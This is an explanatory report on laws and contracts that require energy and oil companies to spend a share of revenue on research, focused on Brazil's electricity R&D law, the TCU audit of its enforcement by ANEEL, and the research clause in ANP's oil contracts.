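# Mandatory percentage-of-revenue research obligations in energy and resource industries

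## What is a revenue-share research obligation, and who pays for it?

A revenue-share research obligation requires a company, by law or contract, to spend a set share of its revenue on research. Governments have placed such obligations mainly on electricity utilities and oil producers, which often hold a local monopoly or extract state-owned resources. These companies usually work under a concession, a contract by which the state lets a company run a public service or extract a public resource on certain conditions. Related arrangements raise research money from the same industries by other means. Several of these date from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when governments were opening electricity monopolies to competition and utilities were cutting their laboratories.

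### Four forms

Under a research obligation in the strict sense, the company spends the money itself, on its own staff or on universities and contractors. Brazil's electricity law of 2000 works this way for most of the country's power companies. Under a levy, the company pays a charge into a fund and someone else chooses the projects. New York's state energy research agency, for example, chooses projects funded by a charge on electricity customers.

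Under an allowance, the regulator lets a company recover research spending from its customers, up to a limit, but does not require it to do any research. Britain's Innovation Funding Incentive, which the energy regulator Ofgem opened to local electricity networks in 2005, is an allowance. Under a royalty earmark, the state reserves part of its usual income from oil, gas or minerals for research, as Colombia does, and the company has no new obligation.

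The forms need separate names because they fail in different ways. A company can meet a duty by relabeling ordinary business spending as research. The finance ministry may divert the money raised by a levy. Companies may ignore an allowance, or use it to charge customers for work they had already planned. An earmark works only as well as the public body that spends it. Actual schemes also mix the forms. *Avançando na cadeia de inovação pelos projetos de PD&I do setor elétrico* (Sanches, 2019) explains that the 1% owed by Brazil's power companies is split among projects they run themselves, the national science fund and the energy ministry's planning studies, so the same law creates both a duty and a levy.

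### Seven choices

Whoever drafts such a scheme has to decide which revenue counts, what percentage to require, who chooses the projects, what qualifies as research, who checks compliance, what happens to unspent money, and what the penalty is for noncompliance.

The amount an obligation raises depends on its base as well as its rate. If a utility bills 100 and 30 of that is tax and sector charges, a 1% duty yields 1 on gross revenue but only 0.7 on net operating revenue, which is what remains after those deductions. The base can also be a physical quantity. In the 1990s the Gas Research Institute, the American gas industry's joint research body, was funded by a charge on the gas flowing through interstate pipelines. The rate is the most visible choice and the easiest to amend, but not every scheme has one. Britain's Low Carbon Networks Fund, a larger allowance that followed the Innovation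 Funding Incentive in 2010, had a ceiling of £500m over five years instead of a percentage.

Under the same British fund, network companies chose the smaller projects themselves and competed for the larger ones before independent assessors. A loose definition of research invites companies to relabel other work as research, while a tight one leads to disallowances (a regulator's refusal to count a project's cost towards the obligation), and companies respond by proposing safe work. A 2015 amendment to the Brazilian law, which Sanches quotes, gives priority to results with practical application, and so favours development over basic science.

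A regulator can check a project before it starts or after it ends. Approval beforehand is slower, but with a check afterwards the company risks having the regulator reject money it has already spent. In Brazil, the electricity regulator, ANEEL, both writes the rules and decides which spending counts towards the obligation.

Companies will almost inevitably have unspent money in the early years. Jamasb and Pollitt (2015), in *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D*, point out that research capacity takes time to build and that a sudden rise in funding may achieve little in the short and medium term. A rule can let the company carry the balance forward, charge interest on it, or move it to a public fund. The sanction for breaking the rule may be a fine or a threat to the concession. An allowance needs neither sanction, because the company's owners bear the cost of any project the regulator rejects.

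### Who bears the cost

Suppose a regulator lets a local electricity network collect exactly its costs, including a fair return to its owners, and these come to 100. The legislature then requires the network to spend 1% of its revenue on research. If the regulator counts this duty as a cost, bills rise to about 101 (strictly 101.01, because the duty applies to the extra revenue too). The increase funds the research and the network's profit stays the same, so customers pay for the research even though the company spends the money. Recovering a cost from customers through regulated prices is called pass-through.

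An oil producer with revenue of 100 cannot do this, because it sells at a world price that it does not set. Say that its costs are 60, that it pays a 10% royalty on revenue and a 30% tax on the remaining 30, and that its owners keep 21. What a 1% duty costs them depends on the deductions:

| Treatment of the 1 spent on research | Owners keep | Cost to owners | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
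| No deduction | 20.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Deductible from profits tax | 20.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Deductible from royalty and profits tax | 20.37 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

With no deduction, an obligation of 1% of revenue takes nearly 5% of this producer's after-tax profit. The producer still owes it in a year when the oil price collapses and there is no profit.

The other forms divide the cost differently. Under Britain's Innovation Funding Incentive, according to Jamasb and Pollitt's 2015 paper, companies could recover up to 90% of what they spent, so a network spending 0.5 out of 100 could charge customers 0.45 and pay the other 0.05 itself. Only that tenth gives the company a reason to care whether the project is any good. With a royalty earmark, the producer in the example still pays its 10. If the state reserves a tenth of that for research, it has 1 less to spend on other things.

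All these figures overstate the burden on a company that would have done some or all of the required research anyway. If it would have done all of it, the obligation costs the company nothing and adds no research. The share of required spending that is extra, known as additionality, matters more to the value of these schemes than the headline rate.

Passing research costs on to customers also depends on monopoly. *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how state utility commissions had long let utilities recover research spending from their customers and even earn a return on approved projects. Competition weakens that arrangement, because a supplier that pays for research has to match the prices of one that does not. The Gas Research Institute met this problem early, when pipeline companies that discounted their rates to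 compete with other pipelines could also cut their payments to the institute. Some of the research managers and officials whom GAO interviewed were therefore interested in a "nonbypassable" charge on all electricity entering the transmission grid, which no supplier could avoid by declining to join.

Jamasb and Pollitt favour public support for energy research, but would rather fund it from general taxation than from customers' bills. They call customer funding "in effect a regressive tax", since poorer households spend a larger share of their income on energy. They think charging by use makes sense when the benefit is cheaper energy, but much of the benefit is instead security of supply and a cleaner environment. These benefits may take decades to arrive, and poor customers who pay now may never see them. The fairness argument is strong, but it assumes that governments would fund the research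 every year, and the decline in public energy research budgets that Jamasb and Pollitt document is a reason to doubt that.

### Why governments step in

The economic case for these obligations starts from spillovers. Others can copy much of what a company learns without paying, so the company's return is smaller than society's and it does too little research. Jamasb and Pollitt (2005), in *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, add that research is also held back by uncertain outcomes and by projects that often can't be split into parts small enough for a small firm.

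None of this is specific to energy, but utilities differ from most companies in how their prices are set. Many regulators now fix prices for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves in the meantime. Suppose the period is five years, and a project costing 1 in year one saves 0.4 a year from year four onwards. The company keeps 0.8 before the regulator resets its prices, and after that the savings go to customers. The company therefore loses money on a project that repays its cost in two and a half years of use, whereas cutting the research budget raises profit at once.

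Spillovers do less harm between monopoly networks than elsewhere, because a network in one region loses nothing when a network in another region copies its idea. For this reason, Jamasb and Pollitt think support for networks works best when it goes to collaborative research. The case for making an oil producer fund research rests on spillovers and on the state's ownership of the oil, because no regulator takes away the producer's savings.

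### The fall in research after liberalisation

Liberalisation, the opening of monopoly industries to competition and private ownership, tested these arguments on a large scale. *Unintended Consequences* (Dooley, 1998) noted early on that many advanced countries were substantially reducing energy research, partly because of deregulation.

The American figures are the most detailed. GAO found that utilities cut their spending on electricity research by about 33% between 1993 and 1996, to $476m, as they prepared for competition. Of the 80 companies it contacted in 1996, 38 expected to cut further and 2 expected to spend more. Utilities' contributions to the Electric Power Research Institute, their main joint research body, fell from $424m to $300m in two years, and they shifted money towards proprietary projects with a quick payback. They cut long-term shared research first, which has the largest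 spillovers.

Deregulation does not explain all of the decline in private energy research. Dooley (1999), in *Energy R&D in the United States*, reports that this research fell by 42% in real terms between 1985 and 1995, but the federal law that set off restructuring dates from 1992, and Dooley also blames lower energy prices. Private research spending across all American industries rose by 34% between 1990 and 1997, so the decline was not part of a general fall in research.

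According to Jamasb and Pollitt's 2015 paper, research spending by Europe's electricity supply industry fell 72% between 1985 and 2004, from €3,774m to €1,063m, while research spending by the makers of its equipment stayed roughly level at about €7,900m. By 2001–03 Britain's local network companies were spending about 0.1% of turnover on research.

It is harder to say how much was lost when utilities cut research. Jamasb and Pollitt's *Electricity Sector Liberalisation and Innovation* found that British patents in non-nuclear and renewable electricity technologies rose after liberalisation, and some of the research spending that was cut had gone to nuclear programmes that Britain was abandoning anyway. The successors to the old state monopoly more or less stopped patenting, while the big international equipment makers patented more, though very little of it in Britain. A sceptic can fairly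 conclude that innovation moved to the suppliers and that nobody needed to force utilities back into it. However, patents are a poor measure of the long-term and network-wide research that utilities dropped, and GAO called the economic consequences of the American cuts unclear. The evidence is convincing that utilities left to themselves do little research, but much weaker on whether making them do more is worth the money.

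Governments acted before that question was answered. By 1998, California, New York and other states were proposing surcharges to fund research that regulated prices had once supported, and Ofgem's allowance followed in 2005. Brazil went furthest, with a 1% duty. That is roughly three times the share of revenue that American utilities chose to spend on research in 1994, which was about 0.3%, and ten times the British figure.

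### The schemes compared

Under Brazilian law, distributors originally owed 0.75% of net operating revenue for research and 0.25% for energy efficiency, according to the July 2000 text reproduced in EDP's *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000). The current version, in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (2000), sets both at 0.50%. Generators owe 1% for research, under the article that JuruaDocs (2000) reprints. For Britain's Innovation Funding Incentive, Jamasb and Pollitt give 0.5% of revenue in 2005, citing an Ofgem document from the year before, and a ceiling of 1% in 2015. The 2005 figure is better sourced. For New York, Pye and Nadel put the state agency's receipts from the new charge at about $7m in 1998.

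California's scheme is also a levy. The oil rules in Brazil and Atlantic Canada are obligations on producers. Colombia and Chile earmark state income from extraction, so the percentage applies to the state's revenue, not the company's.

| Electricity scheme | Start | Form | Base | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, distributors | 2000 | Duty, part paid as a levy | Net operating revenue | At least 0.50% (0.75% at first) |
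| Brazil, generators | 2000 | Duty, part paid as a levy | Net operating revenue | At least 1% |
| New York, system benefits charge | 1998 | Levy | Charge on electricity customers | No revenue share; about $7m to the state agency in 1998 |
| Britain, Innovation Funding Incentive | 2005 | Allowance | Revenue of local network companies | Up to 0.5% |
| Britain, Low Carbon Networks Fund | 2010 | Allowance | None | Up to £500m over five years |

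## How does Brazil's electricity research rule work, and did the utilities comply?

The Brazilian government required power companies to fund research through their concession contracts and generating licences before Congress passed a law about it. In 1998/1999 ANEEL, then a very new regulator, approved a first round of 63 projects worth R$12.9m, according to a 2021 audit by TCU, the federal court of accounts. Law 9,991 of July 2000 turned these separate clauses into a statutory minimum for the sector. Generators came under it gradually. Those with a research clause in their contracts kept the contract's figure until the end of 2005, and those without one owed nothing until January 2006. In the 2005/2006 round, ANEEL approved 542 projects worth R$352m.

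### What each company owes

Distributors now owe at least 0.50% of net operating revenue for research and the same for energy efficiency, while generators owe at least 1%, all of it for research. Under the amended text that the Câmara dos Deputados publishes, transmission companies owe the same as generators, and distribution cooperatives that sell less than 500 gigawatt-hours a year owe nothing.

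The original law's 0.75% research rate for distributors was due to take effect in 2006. A transitional clause set both rates at 0.50% until then, but by the time of the audit Congress had postponed the change four times, most recently to January 2023. Law 15,103 of January 2025 made 0.50% the permanent rate for both.

The law then divides the money again. The table shows the split for a distributor with net operating revenue of R$10bn, which owes R$50m for research and R$50m for efficiency.

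| Destination | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Research: the distributor's own projects | 40% | R$20m |
| Research: FNDCT, the national science fund | 40% | R$20m |
| Research: energy ministry, for planning studies | 20% | R$10m |
| Efficiency: the distributor's own programmes | 80% | R$40m |
| Efficiency: Procel, the national electricity-saving programme | 20% | R$10m |

The distributor therefore spends R$60m itself and hands over R$40m. Only R$20m of the R$100m is research that it controls, equal to 0.2% of revenue. A generator with the same revenue owes R$100m for research and controls R$40m of it, or 0.4%. The share that Brazilian companies control is about the same as the roughly 0.3% that American utilities chose to spend in 1994, although Brazil's total requirement of 1% is much higher.

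The split also gave distributors a reason to welcome the postponements, because they keep four-fifths of the efficiency money but only two-fifths of the research money. The same distributor controls R$60m at the present rates. At 0.75% for research and 0.25% for efficiency, with today's division of the money, it would control R$50m (R$30m for research and R$20m for efficiency) and hand over R$50m. TCU does not suggest that distributors lobbied for the change, and ANEEL told the auditors that it had no influence on the rates.

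At least 30% of the research money in all three pots must go to projects by research institutions in the North, Northeast and Centre-West, the regions outside Brazil's richer South and Southeast. A company can avoid this condition on its own share by giving money to a research institution instead of running projects. Since 2015, companies linked to the energy ministry have been able to count their membership contributions to CEPEL, the sector's main laboratory, towards their research obligation. A 2021 law gave a similar option to every company, provided that ANEEL recognises the institution.

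### The exemption for wind and solar

Since 2002 the law has exempted companies that generate only from wind, solar, biomass, small hydroelectric plants or qualifying cogeneration (the joint production of power and useful heat). The exemption had little effect when these sources were marginal, but they now make up most of Brazil's new capacity. According to the regulator ANEEL's management report for 2025 (*Relatório de Gestão*), wind and solar plants accounted for about 4,640 of the 7,404 megawatts that began operating that year, or 63%. The share of the industry that owed research money therefore shrank as the industry grew.

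Law 15,269 of November 2025 removed the exemption for wind and solar projects that apply for authorisation on or after 1 January 2026. Existing plants keep it, as do biomass, small hydro and cogeneration plants regardless of when they apply. The change will raise money slowly, because a project that applies in 2026 has to be built before it earns revenue and owes the 1%.

### How ANEEL decides what counts

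Until 2007 ANEEL assessed projects before they began. Each company submitted a portfolio once a year, and the regulator published its approvals. This took a lot of staff time, and ANEEL later admitted that nobody had really measured the results. From 2008 it let companies register projects freely and judged the projects at the end.

When a project finishes, the company submits a final report and an audit of its accounts. ANEEL scores the project from 1 to 5 on originality, applicability, relevance and reasonableness of cost, and combines these into a final score. If the final score is below 3, ANEEL disallows spending. The disallowed sum is supposed to go back onto the company's unspent balance, so the company has to spend it again. TCU describes one case in which ANEEL disallowed R$233,692 and then, after an appeal, accepted the whole project.

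A company keeps unspent research money in its own accounts, recorded as a liability, rather than in a government account. Each month it must add interest to the liability at the Selic, Brazil's benchmark rate. The interest protects the value of money that customers have already paid through their bills, but it is a weak penalty for delay. Few companies can borrow at the benchmark rate, so an unspent research balance may well be one of a utility's cheaper sources of finance.

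Rules that ANEEL issued in 2016 added a firmer limit, making a company liable to penalties if its balance on 31 December exceeds what it had to invest over the previous 24 months. The distributor in the example, which must put R$20m a year into its own projects, could hold about R$40m without penalty. The same rules gave companies 48 months to reduce the interest they had already accumulated, by at least a quarter each year.

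GESEL, an electricity research group at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, concluded that without an early check, fear of disallowance could keep companies from investing at all, and the auditors agreed. ANEEL responded that the new system had produced better projects. The average approved project before 2008 cost about R$434,000, while the average completed project registered since then cost R$1.23m, which ANEEL took as a sign that companies had become more selective. However, the figures appear not to be adjusted for inflation, which would account for part of the increase, and a more expensive project is not necessarily a better one.

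ANEEL now assesses proposals before work starts only in "strategic calls", whose themes it sets with other public bodies. Calls on solar power in 2011, energy storage in 2016 and electric vehicles in 2018 drew large sums. According to ANEEL, companies spent well above the minimum in the years they carried out these projects. The auditors considered the calls good practice, partly because they steered money away from companies' internal problems.

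### Did the companies spend the money?

TCU audited the scheme between October 2020 and April 2021 and issued ruling 2,674/2021 that November. The auditors estimated that R$14.6bn had been due for research between 2011 and 2019 across all three destinations. The table covers only the part that companies spend themselves, in millions of reais.

| Year | Due | Spent | Unspent balance, year end |
|---|---|---|---|
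| 2011 | 379.2 | 362.4 | |
| 2012 | 461.5 | 608.5 | |
| 2013 | 468.6 | 378.8 | |
| 2014 | 508.8 | 541.9 | 1,444.3 |
| 2015 | 513.0 | 461.2 | 1,865.1 |
| 2016 | 513.3 | 468.9 | 2,105.3 |
| 2017 | 598.4 | 553.4 | 2,865.0 |
| 2018 | 667.0 | 871.0 | 3,045.6 |
| 2019 | 655.4 | 1,003.2 | 3,095.8 |
| Total | 4,765.2 | 5,249.3 | |

Over the nine years the companies spent R$5.25bn, about 10% more than the R$4.77bn obligation that arose in that period. But they had spent far less than they owed in the decade before, and that debt kept growing with interest, so the unspent balance more than doubled between 2014 and 2019.

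Suppose a company begins with an unspent balance of 100, owes a further 20 each year and spends 22. At an interest rate of 12%, its balance is 110 after one year and about 164 after five, although it has spent more than the new obligation every year. It would have to spend 32 a year to keep the balance at 100.

TCU's explanation is correct but does not account for all of the increase. Between the end of 2014 and the end of 2019, companies reported spending R$411m more than fell due, yet the balance rose by R$1,652m. Interest alone could have caused this only if it had averaged about 18% a year on the opening balances, which is higher than the Selic was at any point in the period. The oddest year is 2017, when companies fell R$45m short and the balance rose by R$760m. Disallowed spending that returned to the balance could explain some of this, as could mistakes or changes of method in the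 companies' returns. The auditors did not reconcile the two series, but they warned that the R$3.1bn was based entirely on what companies had declared, and that ANEEL did not know how much of it companies had already committed to projects under contract.

Of the R$3.1bn, about R$1.4bn was still within the time allowed and R$1.7bn was overdue. For the sector as a whole, the balance equaled nearly five years of the 2019 obligation, although the limit was two years.

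Compliance varied between companies, which sector totals don't show. In 2019 ANEEL's internal auditors found 36% of companies in default on their research spending and 76% holding more accumulated interest than the rules allowed. They put the total at R$2.1bn. Since the sector spent more than the minimum that year, some companies must have spent far more than their yearly obligation while others left their balances unspent.

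The surge in 2018 and 2019 has two plausible causes. The storage and electric vehicle calls gave companies large projects approved in advance. The 24-month limit of 2016 gave companies with large balances a reason to hurry, and the deadline for clearing old interest was approaching. Spending was R$147m above the minimum in 2012, after the 2011 solar call and before the limit existed, which suggests that advance approval can raise spending by itself. But one earlier peak is weak evidence, and spending fell below the minimum again in 2013.

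In their account of the defaults, the auditors mention inspections that ANEEL had opened but no fines. They proposed no further measures because ANEEL was already acting to reduce the balance and identify the companies in default, and because they had already proposed ordering it to report on those inspections. By then, Congress had redirected some of the uncommitted money to lowering electricity bills.

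The rule was even harder to enforce for the 60% that companies pay to the science fund and the energy ministry. A company that pays late owes a 2% fine and interest of 1% a month, on top of an adjustment for inflation. But each company itself declares how much it owes. For 2016–2019, companies told ANEEL that they owed the ministry R$1,225m, but Treasury records showed receipts of R$969m, leaving R$256m, about a fifth, unaccounted for. The ministry said it had neither the tools nor the legal power to check the companies' calculations. ANEEL said it was not responsible for collecting the money, citing a 2011 legal opinion.

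For the science fund, the Treasury's system recorded R$1,931m received against R$2,450m due. But Finep, the public agency that manages the fund, produced records from another government system showing R$2,574m. That was more than the companies owed, so TCU dropped the suspicion of a shortfall. Nobody explained why the two systems differed by over R$600m on the same receipts. None of the three bodies compared its records with the others' or checked companies' payments against the revenue used to calculate them.

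### ANEEL's controls

The auditors drew 60 files at random from 310 that ANEEL, the regulator, supplied. ANEEL had taken an average of 891 days to assess a finished project, although its own rules set a limit of 120. Even the quickest assessment took 148 days. In the slowest case, a company filed its papers in November 2013 and ANEEL first responded in May 2020.

During these long delays, a company cannot know whether it has met its obligation, and if ANEEL rejects the spending years later, the people who ran the project may have left. The delays also mean that recent spending totals include a great deal of money that ANEEL had not yet accepted.

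The delays were partly due to staffing. Eleven specialists and one administrative analyst ran both the research programme and the energy efficiency programme. They tracked about 6,000 projects, worth R$7.6bn, in an Excel spreadsheet. ANEEL agreed that this was not ideal and said it had been developing a proper system since 2018.

Other weaknesses were smaller, but several of them made it hard to tell whether a company had complied:

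- ANEEL had disallowed spending in 14 of the files, and the auditors could not establish in any of them how the money had returned to the company's balance. Companies reported their own balances and the regulator checked them only occasionally.
- Companies must share with customers part of what they earn by selling the rights to their inventions. ANEEL added up the figures that companies declared and did not verify them.
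- Institutions in the North, Northeast and Centre-West had received 21.44% of the companies' project spending by March 2021, against the legal minimum of 30%. The auditors found no system for monitoring the minimum, and ANEEL's own impact study had already acknowledged that companies were not observing it.

The regional shortfall is the clearest breach of the law itself, because it does not depend on interest calculations or the timing of an assessment. A company can easily break this kind of rule unintentionally, since each project may be reasonable while the total falls short, and nobody was tracking the total.

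The auditors described the faults in the files as isolated and mostly minor. They withdrew four of their eight complaints about missing documents after the regulator, ANEEL, explained that it had assessed older projects by letter. They also found that an earlier problem had been solved. In 2019 the internal auditors had reported that one official had done 88% of the evaluations, but by 2021 more than 15 officials were taking part.

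The auditors proposed that the court order ANEEL to report within 180 days on its inspection of companies' payments. They also wanted ANEEL to adopt broader performance measures and to study whether to bring back some form of assessment before projects begin. ANEEL argued that it had already weighed the 2008 change, but the auditors kept the recommendation for a study because they thought the lack of an early check could still stop companies from investing. According to TCU's summary of the case, the court issued orders and recommendations and planned to monitor whether the agencies carried them out.

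### What has changed since the audit

When the auditors finished, ANEEL was rewriting its rules to emphasise innovation. It had found that the programme did well by scientific standards but much less well at producing innovations, because the scoring rewarded academic performance. Companies had also complained that the rules did not let ANEEL reward the best projects. The regulator now calls the scheme its research, development and innovation programme, and in 2025 it presented the first ANEEL Innovation Award.

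ANEEL seems to be assessing projects faster. It reports that in 2025 it assessed more than 1,000 research and efficiency projects and recognised the spending on them, whereas it had counted 946 completed research projects for the whole of 2008–2020. The 2025 number combines two programmes, so it is a poor guide to how long a company now waits for an answer. ANEEL also approved five hydrogen projects, worth about R$196m, under a strategic call.

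The record on enforcement is more mixed. ANEEL, which decides whether companies have met an obligation worth hundreds of millions of reais a year, completed eight inspections of the research and efficiency programmes in 2025, focusing on whether companies had handed over the money that Congress had redirected to reducing electricity bills. That is a small number for a sector with 103 distributors, as well as generators and transmission companies. The regulator hired new specialists through a national civil service examination, but a budget freeze in the same year forced it to cut inspections, shorten its opening hours and reduce its contracted staff.

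The audit's last sector-wide balance, R$3.1bn in December 2019, is now a poor guide to what companies owe. Starting in September 2020, part of that balance and part of each year's new money were redirected to electricity bills. Under the current law the redirection ended on 31 December 2025, so from 2026 the full 40% should again be available for companies' projects. The older balance fell partly because Congress took the money, so a lower figure today would not by itself prove that companies had become better at spending it.

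### The energy efficiency half

Distributors owe as much for energy efficiency as for research, and they spend most of the efficiency money themselves. The law defines its purpose as efficiency in end use, which means helping customers use less electricity. Distributors may spend up to 80% of their programme money on low-income homes on the subsidised "social tariff", poor communities and rural areas. For the distributor in the example, that is up to R$32m of its R$40m. Amendments since 2021 have also let distributors install renewable generation on public buildings and, since 2025, on buildings owned by non-profit community associations. These installations cut bills without necessarily reducing electricity use, so the category now covers more than efficiency in the usual sense.

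To receive its 20%, Procel must meet conditions that do not apply to the science fund or the energy ministry. A coordinating group must submit a spending plan and accounts for the previous year, and a committee that includes distributors and industrial consumers must approve them. ANEEL must hold a public hearing on both. If the group misses the deadline for its plan, the money becomes available to the distributors' own programmes. Congress added these conditions in 2016, when it gave Procel its share.

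There is less evidence on what the efficiency money achieved. The energy ministry told TCU that it had originally expected a market for efficiency services to exist by 2005, and that it had supported each postponement of the lower rate because the market still needed investment. The auditors asked for an assessment of whether the extra money had built that market, but none existed by 2021, when Congress had kept the rate at twice the planned level for about fifteen years. The auditors had planned to propose ordering the ministry to study which rates would be efficient, but dropped this when the ministry described three studies it expected to begin in the second half of 2021.

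ANEEL told the auditors about some early benefits, such as growth in specialist energy-saving companies and in the range of appliances with Procel's efficiency label, but conceded that it had not measured the results of that period. Its assessment unit now maintains data on investment and energy savings. For 2025, ANEEL highlighted a national energy efficiency olympiad for schoolchildren and projects for vulnerable communities and people affected by extreme weather. These may be good uses of the money, but they do not closely match the ministry's argument that the higher rate would create a commercial market for saving electricity.

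## How does the research clause in Brazil's oil contracts work?

Oil producers' contracts in Brazil, not a statute, set the share of revenue they must spend on research. The constitution gives the federal government a monopoly over oil and gas production and lets it contract companies to do the work. The petroleum law of 1997 gives ANP, the oil, gas and biofuels regulator, the job of encouraging research and new technology. From 1998, ANP did so by adding a research clause to its contracts. In a technical note on the clause, ANP (2025) treats the obligation as part of what a company gives in return for extracting a non-renewable resource. The clause is separate from CT-Petro, the oil account of the national science fund, which draws on royalties.

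### Rates

The research obligation depends on the type of contract. Under a concession, the company owns the oil it produces and pays the state royalties and taxes. It owes 1% of gross revenue for research, but only from fields on which it pays "special participation", an extra charge on very large fields. Under production sharing, the company gives the state part of the oil and owes 1% of gross revenue for research from every field in the contract area. Brazil has auctioned production-sharing contracts since 2013 for the pre-salt, the giant offshore deposits beneath a thick layer of salt. These contracts supplied a third of national output in May 2025, according to Silva's *Resultado dos Contratos de Partilha de Produção Para o Brasil*, a presentation from the state company that manages them.

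The lowest rate, 0.5%, applies to the 2010 transfer-of-rights contract. In that contract, the government sold the right to produce a fixed volume of pre-salt oil to Petrobras, the oil company it controls.

The special participation test matters most when profits are low. ANP's *Indústria Nacional do Petróleo e do Gás Natural*, a section of its 2026 yearbook, explains that the agency charges special participation at rising rates on a field's quarterly revenue after deducting royalties, investment, operating costs, depreciation and taxes. A concession field whose costs exceed its revenue should therefore owe neither special participation nor research spending, while a production-sharing field would still owe 1% of its sales. Small concession fields that never reach the special participation threshold owe no research spending.

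These exceptions reduce the total research obligation fairly little, because they exempt small fields and a few enormous ones produce most of the oil. Brazil produced almost 1.4 billion barrels in 2025, worth about R$520bn at the average reference price of R$377.32 a barrel. The research obligation for that year was R$4.3bn, or roughly 0.8% of the oil's value.

### The obligation for one field

A field that produces 100,000 barrels a day sells 36.5 million barrels a year, worth about R$13.8bn at the 2025 price. Natural gas also counts but is left out here. At 1%, the research obligation is R$138m, though under the transfer-of-rights contract it would be R$69m. If two companies hold 60% and 40% of the field, ANP expects R$83m from the first and R$55m from the second. The partners are jointly liable, so neither has met its obligation until both shares are met.

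The contracts also control who does the research. Oil companies may use their own laboratories in Brazil, such as Petrobras's research centre, or pay "accredited institutions", which are universities and research institutes approved by ANP. They may also pay Brazilian companies, often suppliers to the oil industry. A company counts as Brazilian if it is registered and run in Brazil under Brazilian law, so a foreign group's local subsidiary can qualify. The table shows the minimum shares in ANP's note applied to the example field.

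| Contract | Accredited institutions | Brazilian companies | Company's free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, rounds 0–10 (1998–2008) | At least 50% (R$69m) | No minimum | Up to 50% (R$69m) |
| Concessions, rounds 11–13, and first production-sharing round (2013–15) | At least 50% (R$69m) | At least 10% (R$14m) | Up to 40% (R$55m) |
| Concessions from round 14, and production sharing from round 2 (2017 onwards) | 30–40% (R$41m–55m) | 30–40% (R$41m–55m) | 20–40% (R$28m–55m) |
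| Transfer of rights | 100% (R$69m) | None | None |

Despite the half rate in the transfer-of-rights contract, universities receive R$69m from the example field, the same as the minimum under an early concession. An early concession would require Petrobras to spend another R$69m on research, which it could do in its own laboratories.

Later rounds moved money from universities towards suppliers, but only for new contracts. Tupi, which generated 26.1% of the whole obligation in 2025, is a concession that Petrobras and its partners won in the second round in 2000, so its owners need not spend anything with suppliers. However, Resolution 918 (ANP, 2023), the regulation now in force, allows up to 30% of the institutions' minimum share to go to a Brazilian company that works on an innovation project with one of them. In the example, that is R$21m of the R$69m.

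Projects must take place in Brazil and last no more than five years. Besides basic and applied research, ANP accepts experimental development, prototypes and pilot plants. It also accepts some spending that only supports research, such as building laboratories, training students and helping small suppliers start manufacturing a new product. Companies submitted 758 projects in 2024, with planned spending of almost R$14bn, according to *Cláusula que transforma* (Moura, 2025), a presentation from ANP's technology department. Of these, 421 were applied research and 37 were basic research.

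### Yearly amounts

The table shows ANP's figures for what companies owed each year, in billions of reais, not adjusted for inflation. The 2015–2024 figures come from Moura and the 2025 figure comes from the yearbook.

| Year | Obligation |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 1.3 |
| 2018 | 2.0 |
| 2019 | 1.9 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| 2021 | 3.0 |
| 2022 | 4.4 |
| 2023 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 4.2 |
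| 2025 | 4.3 |

Oil sells in dollars but the companies owe reais, so the obligation is roughly the percentage rate × barrels produced × the dollar price per barrel × the exchange rate in reais per dollar. It can change with production, the oil price or the exchange rate.

Higher oil prices caused most of the increase in the research obligation between 2020 and 2022. Brent crude, the international benchmark, averaged about $42 a barrel in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and about $100 in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The obligation nearly tripled, more than the price rise alone would produce. A higher price also raises a field's net revenue, so some concession fields may have begun to pay special participation and therefore to owe research money.

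The research obligation rose 8.5% in 2024 although oil output fell 1%, according to T&B Petroleum's *ANP Releases Consolidated Data for the Regulated Sector in 2024* (2025). Oil was also slightly cheaper in dollars than in 2023, but the exchange rate mattered more, because a dollar cost about 8% more reais.

The obligation rose in 2025 because output grew by 12%. The reference price fell 11.8% in dollars but only 3.9% in reais, because the real had weakened again. Together, these changes should have raised the obligation by about 7.6%, but ANP reports a rise of 2.7%. The gap is probably due to where the new oil came from. Two of the platforms that started up that year serve Búzios, which lies partly under the transfer-of-rights contract and so owes half the usual rate on some of its oil. The state's income from special participation also fell 7.7%, which suggests a poorer year for the big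 concession fields that owe the full 1%.

Swings as large as the doubling between 2020 and 2021 are hard to manage because research capacity takes time to build. ANP's rules reduce the problem by giving companies 18 months to spend each year's money and letting them count any excess spending toward later years.

### Who pays

Petrobras owed R$2.9bn, or 65.9%, of the 2025 obligation. Its share of oil output was slightly lower, at about 61% in July 2025 according to Silva's figures. The scheme therefore depends heavily on one company, which the federal government controls. When Petrobras spends more on research than it would have chosen to, the Treasury receives less in dividends.

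Customers pay for the electricity duty, while the owners pay for the oil clause, less any tax deduction. Congress can change the electricity duty for the whole sector at once, but the oil percentage is a term of a signed contract, so it is much harder for a later government to cut the rate or divert the money. The contracts also make the clause harder to improve. The government had to wait for new bidding rounds to guarantee suppliers a share, and the older fields that supply much of the money kept their original terms.

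### How ANP checks the spending

Most research projects need no approval in advance. Under ANP's resolution, the company sends a work plan within 90 days of starting a project or signing the contract for it, and a final report within 120 days of the end. By 30 September each year it also files a consolidated report on each oil contract.

ANP gives prior approval only for projects in seven categories that are not research in the strict sense, including laboratory building, supplier training and non-routine engineering. It has 45 days to decide, but that period restarts whenever it asks the company for something. For other projects, a company can ask ANP whether the work counts as research, and ANP has 60 days to answer. This should relieve some of the fear of disallowance found among power companies, but the answer covers only whether the project is research, and the agency can still reject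 individual costs later.

After a project ends, ANP considers whether it was relevant to the industry, whether it was really research, whether the costs fit the work and what it produced. Much of the review consists of checking costs. The resolution lists the permitted kinds of expense for each type of recipient, caps salaries at the limit for public servants and forbids using the money to pay profit. The ban on profit probably makes the work less attractive to suppliers.

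Some costs can be counted without receipts. A university may add 5% for administration and 15% for the use of its buildings, and an oil company may count management costs of up to 5% of its project spending. In the example, R$131m of projects and R$6.6m of management would meet the obligation.

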